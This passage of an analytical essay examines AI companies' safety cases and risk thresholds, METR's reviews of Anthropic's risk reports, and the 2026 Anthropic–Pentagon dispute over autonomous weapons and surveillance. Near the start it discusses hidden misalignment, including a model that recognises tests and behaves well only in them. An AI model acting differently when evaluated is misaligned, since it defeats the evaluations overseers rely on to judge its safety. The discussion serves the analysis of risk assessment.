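Anthropic supports step 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of how they behave. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

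This reasoning is sound only if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. If the model is initially as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely to look good if it is aligned, four independent pieces would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If all four depended on one shared assumption, they might count for little more than one piece, which would leave the chance at about 25%. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could make both its own assessment and the record of earlier models look too good. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

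### An argument that a reviewer rejected

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a simpler case from Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model.

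METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument was about full automation, and it did not consider that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

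The small sample is a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. Even if all 15 employees had said the model could not do their work, up to about 18% of similar employees might disagree. With 14 answers instead of 15, that figure would be about 19%. Even a survey of the whole company would measure only what employees believed, and they could all be wrong.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported this conclusion. A developer can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument, but may reuse that argument for a later model when the conclusion is wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

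### What the thresholds measure

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. In older industries it is often a number of deaths. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found numerical risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, because nobody has data on how often a new capability leads to a catastrophe. Such a threshold signals when to act but does not specify how many deaths would be acceptable.

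Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. A model could meet the research threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet it if two conditions held:

- The company observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and twice the rate it would otherwise expect.
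- The automation of research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

"Twice" here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress matched what a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, the doubled rate would match an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Crossing a threshold used to have stricter consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but any competitor could use it to excuse itself.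 Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models define risk tiers, mainly by capability, for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. They must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if they judge that a model meets them. Companies therefore still set and apply their own thresholds, but they must explain their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules. GovAI observes that company frameworks had already served as a foundation for this law and for laws in California and New York.

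### Anthropic crosses its threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators.

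METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning. METR published a broader assessment on 5 November, the same day as the review. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

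In the same week, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from that assessment and the wording of the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

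The models can hardly have changed much between the two versions of the prospectus, so Anthropic had mainly revised a judgment. The measurements could not have settled the matter. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, somebody has to decide which mistake would be worse. For an early warning, being late is usually worse, which is a good reason to include expected progress in the definition.

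AI companies can revise the risk thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by the company's own account, its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be easier to apply, since the old wording was vague. But the company seems to have changed the threshold at about the time its models reached it, so readers have reason to ask for a justification beyond clarity.

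### A company's signature and an official's

At the Pentagon, more senior officials must sign off on higher risks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether the company goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public purpose. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the decision relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that the company's models add little to the danger other models already pose. Whether Anthropic needs higher approval therefore depends on the kind of argument it makes as well as on the danger.

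The people who accept the risk also have different interests. An official who accepts the risk of a drone may strongly want the drone, but she does not usually own shares in the company that makes it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders. In the terms of Hansson's ethical risk analysis, a founder can be both a decision-maker and a beneficiary, while nearly everyone else is exposed to a catastrophic risk without any part in the decision.

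Officials answer to ministers, and a legislature can question them or cut their budget. This accountability gives officials some authority to accept risks for the citizens who elected the legislature, but not for people in other countries. No electorate gave Anthropic such authority. The company partly concedes this in its policy, writing that third parties would ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate.

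Anthropic is in some respects more open than the military. A military official's reasons for accepting a risk usually aren't published, while Anthropic publishes a long report every three to six months. The company promises to show the complete version to at least 200 employees, to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. An engineer on a classified weapons programme has fewer ways to object in public.

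Secrecy limits this advantage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since faster competitors could increase the risk the threshold covers. Redaction also protects the company's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

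### Borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. They call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They are mainly concerned with military uses, where an official may read "safety case" and assume that a system meets established defence standards.

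The first objection is that the work was done in the wrong order. Elected representatives and regulators should set a threshold for how much risk the public will bear, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework reversed part of this by deriving a target from a safety case. An engineer who both sets the target and judges whether the system meets it can always adjust the target or the judgment to make the two agree.

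Khlaaf and West also find the claims too vague to test. A developer may argue that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. By contrast, engineers can give an emergency shutdown system a safety integrity level, the strictest of which allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the system is needed. Finally, Khlaaf and West object that AI companies test models in general, although safety depends on how a model is used. Aviation authorities do not certify every kind of vehicle with one test, and solving puzzles does not show that a model can safely help choose targets.

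The last objection is convincing for weapons, because an army can specify what it wants a model to do and test that. Numbers are harder to provide for catastrophes. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. They can run that many trials on a valve, but not on a global disaster that has never happened, so a precise probability for one would probably be a guess.

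Khlaaf and West also describe the older standards too favorably. Starr's limit for nuclear power was an engineer's recommendation, based on the risks people already accept in daily life. The Pentagon's standard lets the official in charge decide what is acceptable, and the Nimrod had a traditional safety case. These weaknesses suggest that public control over thresholds has always been incomplete, but they do not excuse AI companies. Khlaaf and West are right that a company with a product to sell is a poor substitute for public control.

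Defenders of the companies' approach can reply that a published case is open to criticism even if it is imperfect. The airmen at the Nimrod's base could not object to the aircraft's safety case because they had never heard of it. METR found the gap in Anthropic's February argument because the argument was written down, and it expected the company to revise the report in response. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, was at first sceptical about the risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that the August report contains much new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

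The reply depends on what happens after someone criticizes a report. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, after people had been using the model for months, and Anthropic's policy would not have required it to withdraw the model. Reviewers also work on the company's terms. When METR staff reviewed the argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not use the veto or redact anything. The same criticism would have much more force if a regulator had the power to stop a release.

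### Ethics as part of the case

A safety case can be extended to cover ethical questions. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, present a template in which the main claim is that it is ethically acceptable to use a system in a particular setting. The group, based at the University of York, built the template on four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy and ensuring justice, with transparency supporting all four. The developer argues that the system brings real benefits, that the remaining risks are tolerable, and that people keep enough control over their lives. The justice argument then addresses whether these benefits, risks and constraints are distributed fairly among everyone affected.

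The York template's worked example is a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. In the invented city discussed earlier, driverless cars halved total deaths but made people who never used a car 50% more likely to die on the road. An ordinary safety case could succeed by citing the drop in total deaths. Under the York template, the developer would also have to justify the extra risk to people who gained nothing from the cars, and if it could not, the main claim would fail.

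The template gives objectors a definite place to raise an ethical question, so it can absorb questions that a failure rate hides. It cannot determine how many additional deaths a fairer distribution is worth, or ensure that the author lists everyone affected. Someone who believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill could challenge an autonomous weapon under the principle of autonomy or justice. The ministry would then have to answer in moral terms, but the template could not establish who was right.

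It could also become another exercise in filling boxes. Haddon-Cave warned that people find elaborate diagrams of safety arguments persuasive whatever their quality, and quoted a warning from Habli himself and Tim Kelly about an "illusion of truth" in such diagrams. The danger may be greater in ethics, because an unfair distribution of risk can continue for years without anything like the fire that eventually exposes a bad argument about fuel pipes.

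The British standard BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies hazard analysis to the ethics of robots. An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, which includes damage to people's psychological wellbeing and to society. The standard lists hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. Designers identify the hazards, assess the risks, reduce them and check whether the measures work, much as they would for a physical hazard.

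Suppose a care home buys a robot seal that responds to stroking. Some residents with dementia believe it is alive and become calmer. Under BS 8611, the designers should record deception as a hazard, and might respond by telling families what the robot is and training staff not to encourage the belief. They can test whether staff follow that training, but no test can determine whether a comforting false belief wrongs the person who holds it. Residents' families, staff and, where possible, the residents themselves still have to judge that.

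BS 8611 takes a position on one of the questions that weapons standards leave out. One of its general principles is that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans. Under that principle, lowering such a robot's failure rate does not make it acceptable. But the standard is guidance, so an arms manufacturer can ignore it without breaking the law.

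## The 2026 dispute over Claude and autonomous weapons

A supplier can also use a contract to limit what armed forces do with its product. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the terms for Pentagon work always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

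For a while the Pentagon seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo then made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts.

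Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, is also its under secretary for research and engineering, and his office oversees reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* gives his account of the talks. He asked Anthropic to imagine that a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and the company offered an exception for that case. When he asked about a drone swarm, it offered another exception. Michael replied that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account.

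On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that no other supplier had raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

### Two refusals and two reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance "is incompatible with democratic values". He conceded that some of it is legal, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. But AI can now combine those scattered records into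 a picture of anyone's life, and he thought the law had not caught up.

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not call the weapons incompatible with any value or principle. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

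The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

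Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the break. It had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If a company allows every lawful use, whether its model may choose whom to kill depends on the law and the Pentagon's own policy. The law of war would not protect retreating conscripts from such a model, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy.

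### An objection that expires

Better performance would have opposite effects on Amodei's two objections.

| | Mass domestic surveillance | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's main objection | It threatens citizens' liberties | Today's models are not reliable enough |
| Effect of a more accurate model | The threat grows | The objection weakens |
| Test results that would answer the objection | None | Enough realistic trials without a wrong engagement |

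Suppose an official wants to use a model to find out who attended a protest. Protesters have more reason to fear a model that is right 99.9% of the time than one that misidentifies a third of the people it names, because the more accurate model lets the official find nearly everyone.

Suppose Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed that a weapon is reliable enough if it makes no more than one wrong engagement in 1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 realistic trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that a weapon met this standard, and Amodei's main objection would then be gone. But his statement did not name a failure rate or a threshold, so readers couldn't tell whether the objection would last six months or twenty years. This omission also left Anthropic free to decide when its model had become good enough.

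Amodei also objected on grounds of oversight. He said that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that professional troops show, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". In an interview clip broadcast by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, he said that today's systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" and that there was "an oversight question too". More accurate targeting would not settle the oversight question, because somebody would still have to decide who can stop the weapon and who is responsible for its mistakes. But this objection is also conditional, since people could build the guardrails.

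Amodei's objection to surveillance is narrower than its wording suggests. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and his limit covered only Americans, so it would not protect a villager abroad whom a drone watches for months.

### Expertise without authority

Amodei had good reasons to argue from reliability. If he had told the Pentagon that a machine should never choose whom to kill, he would have been a businessman telling an elected government how to fight. It is much more ordinary for a manufacturer to warn that its product is unfit for a particular use. If a maker of car brakes refused to sell them for fighter jets, nobody would accuse it of trying to set military policy.

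Amodei largely kept to that role. In an email to Michael in January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. In his public statement, he acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

He also appealed to the safety of troops, refusing to supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". An officer who would never support a ban on autonomous weapons can agree with that. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it "ludicrous" to suggest using any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, in comments that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon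 tensions*. The appeal to safety may not cover foreign civilians, because "America's" could apply to "civilians" as well as "warfighters".

Hegseth and Trump were not persuaded that Anthropic was only offering advice, and they had a point. A contractual limit gives the supplier some control over the customer, whatever the reason for the limit. Michael said in a court declaration that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. But if a supplier knows best where its model fails, and the customer needs its consent for each exception, that expertise starts to give the supplier authority over the customer.

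Wood argues that reliability depends on the task, so a reliability objection also invites this kind of bargaining. Michael's other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. If unreliability is the only problem with autonomous weapons, Anthropic should permit that laser as soon as it works well enough, and the parties have to discuss every new weapon separately.

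The Pentagon might have found an objection of principle easier to accept in these cases. Michael's missile, drone swarm and laser examples all involve machines attacking other machines, so the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have allowed them without needing an exception. The Red Cross's proposed restrictions on other targets would still apply. The ban would also have ruled out a drone that picks men out of a crowd, however accurate the drone became.

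### What readers noticed

Some readers saw within a day that the two limits were different in kind. Matrice Jacobine (2026) had posted a copy of Amodei's statement, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. A user called quinn commented that the surveillance limit was a moral line, while the weapons limit was "not wrong but early". Quinn took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would happily power such weapons once its models were reliable enough, and worried that some of the company's employees and supporters had not noticed.

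Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as "ethical red lines", though Amodei had defended the weapons limit mainly on technical grounds. The editorial *The ‘secretary of war’ and a tech CEO shouldn’t be the only ones debating ethical use of AI* was more careful. It praised Anthropic for treating mass surveillance as a violation of rights but called the company "no clear-cut hero" because it was willing to help with autonomous weapons later.

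Amodei's reliability argument gives no reason to object to a weapon that works reliably. A perfectly reliable Claude, told to attack every man with a rifle, would kill all forty herders without an error. The argument also doesn't address the objection that a machine should not make that choice at all. It applies only to frontier models like Claude, and a smaller, specialised classifier might pass the tests much sooner.

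Matrice Jacobine objected that autonomous weapons would let a dictator rule with very few people. Dictators have had to worry that ordinary soldiers might refuse to fire on their fellow citizens or might turn on the dictator, and autonomous weapons would remove that risk. This objection gets stronger as the weapons become more reliable, because they would also be more likely to obey. Amodei had a similar fear, and in a January essay he had called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons as well as surveillance, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

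Matrice Jacobine also claims that such weapons give law-abiding democracies no real battlefield advantage because human reflexes are already so good. This claim is much weaker, because even the best reflexes won't help a person who has 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile and can't tell by eye what to shoot at.

### Whether the reliability claim was right

Before the dispute became public, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, had called for a wider ban in a 2025 conference paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. She argued that governments should keep generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon until engineers can predict when it will hallucinate, or invent some or all of its output. Her ban would cover many weapons that Anthropic's limit did not, because she did not think human supervision would solve the problem. Operators who receive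 a lot of false information under time pressure can become overloaded and approve whatever the system recommends.

Cummings draws on driverless cars, which have a longer public record than AI weapons. She reports that they have had about twice as many crashes after detecting objects that did not exist as after missing real ones. Typically, the car brakes hard for nothing and gets hit from behind. She doubts that AI can handle more ambiguous decisions. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq put up a sign in English identifying a factory as a baby milk plant. The United States bombed it, saying it made biological weapons, and people still dispute what it was. Anyone deciding whether to bomb such a place has to consider whether the sign is a trick and whether the owners have converted the plant. Testers would also have no known correct answer against which to score a machine's.

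Much of her evidence is out of date, but better performance alone does not meet her condition for lifting the ban, which is that engineers can predict the errors. She cites studies in which GPT-4 produced successful plans in only about 12% of attempts without significant human help. She also argues that generative AI struggles with mathematics, but by November 2026 Anthropic had made a breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem. Yet a model can solve very hard problems and still fail unpredictably on easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents became only slightly more reliable over two years in which they completed many more tasks.

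Waymo's record is a better reason for doubt. Its cars make strange, unpredicted mistakes but still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A system with unpredictable errors can therefore be safer than a person, at least on public roads, where hardly anyone is trying to make it fail and it can usually stop when uncertain.

Heidy Khlaaf, who accuses AI companies of using safety vocabulary without the discipline behind it, thinks the argument over red lines distracted people from the technology's inaccuracy. Khlaaf applies the reliability objection both to systems that fire by themselves and to systems that recommend targets to people, while Anthropic applied it only to the first kind. Amodei described partly autonomous weapons as vital, and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's military uses. The company could answer that a person checks Claude's suggestions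 before anyone acts on them. This answer holds if the person has an hour and independent evidence, but not if an officer approves a name every 20 seconds.

None of these critics had tested Claude in a weapon. The best support for Amodei's claim is that there is no public evidence that a frontier model can choose targets reliably in combat, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use one for that.

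### Unpredictability in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a war or hide biases in it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining objection was that it could not trust Anthropic.

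This is close to Ryan's distinction between trust and reliance. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before using it, and a version did not change after delivery, so officials could reasonably rely on it. They were worried about the people who would train the next version.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges raised Claude's unpredictability in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Amodei had publicly cited a "basic unpredictability" in AI models as a reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons. The judges suggested that it could justify keeping Claude out of the Pentagon altogether, but the same reasoning would exclude the models of Google, OpenAI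 and xAI.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had said it had no remote switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority assumed that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the legal definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

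On that reading, Amodei's choice between reliability and principle made no legal difference. A supplier could be a supply chain risk whether it limits its model because the model makes mistakes or because it thinks the use is wrong. A disagreement about what the military should do with AI thus became a question about the security of its supplies, which the Pentagon was entitled to answer. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

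Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. The dispute did not require either court to decide whether a machine should choose which people to kill.

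### Governing and completing a task

In late November, AI executives argued about a broader version of the same question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view often argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same reasoning applies to other decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

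Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, the month he refused the Pentagon's terms, Amodei told the New York Times that people would want AI to take over life-and-death decisions. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he opposes AI governing society but distinguishes this from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He compared AI government to autocracy, which he said people should reject even if it makes decisions more efficiently. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic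 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, which gives the accusation some force, though Anthropic's own objection to autonomous weapons was only for the time being.

The distinction matches the two grounds he gave in February, when he judged surveillance by its effect on self-government and weapons by whether the model can do the job. But choosing whom to kill does not fit neatly on either side. A single strike on a rocket launcher has a beginning and an end, and testers can score it. A system that decides over a year which men in a district are fighters exercises one of a government's most serious powers, and the people who live there have no vote on how it decides.

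If that is a task, good enough test results would settle the matter for Amodei, but they would not if it is governing. Military necessity would not settle it then either, because he also wrote that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Reading it as governing would be hard to reconcile with his February suggestion that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.
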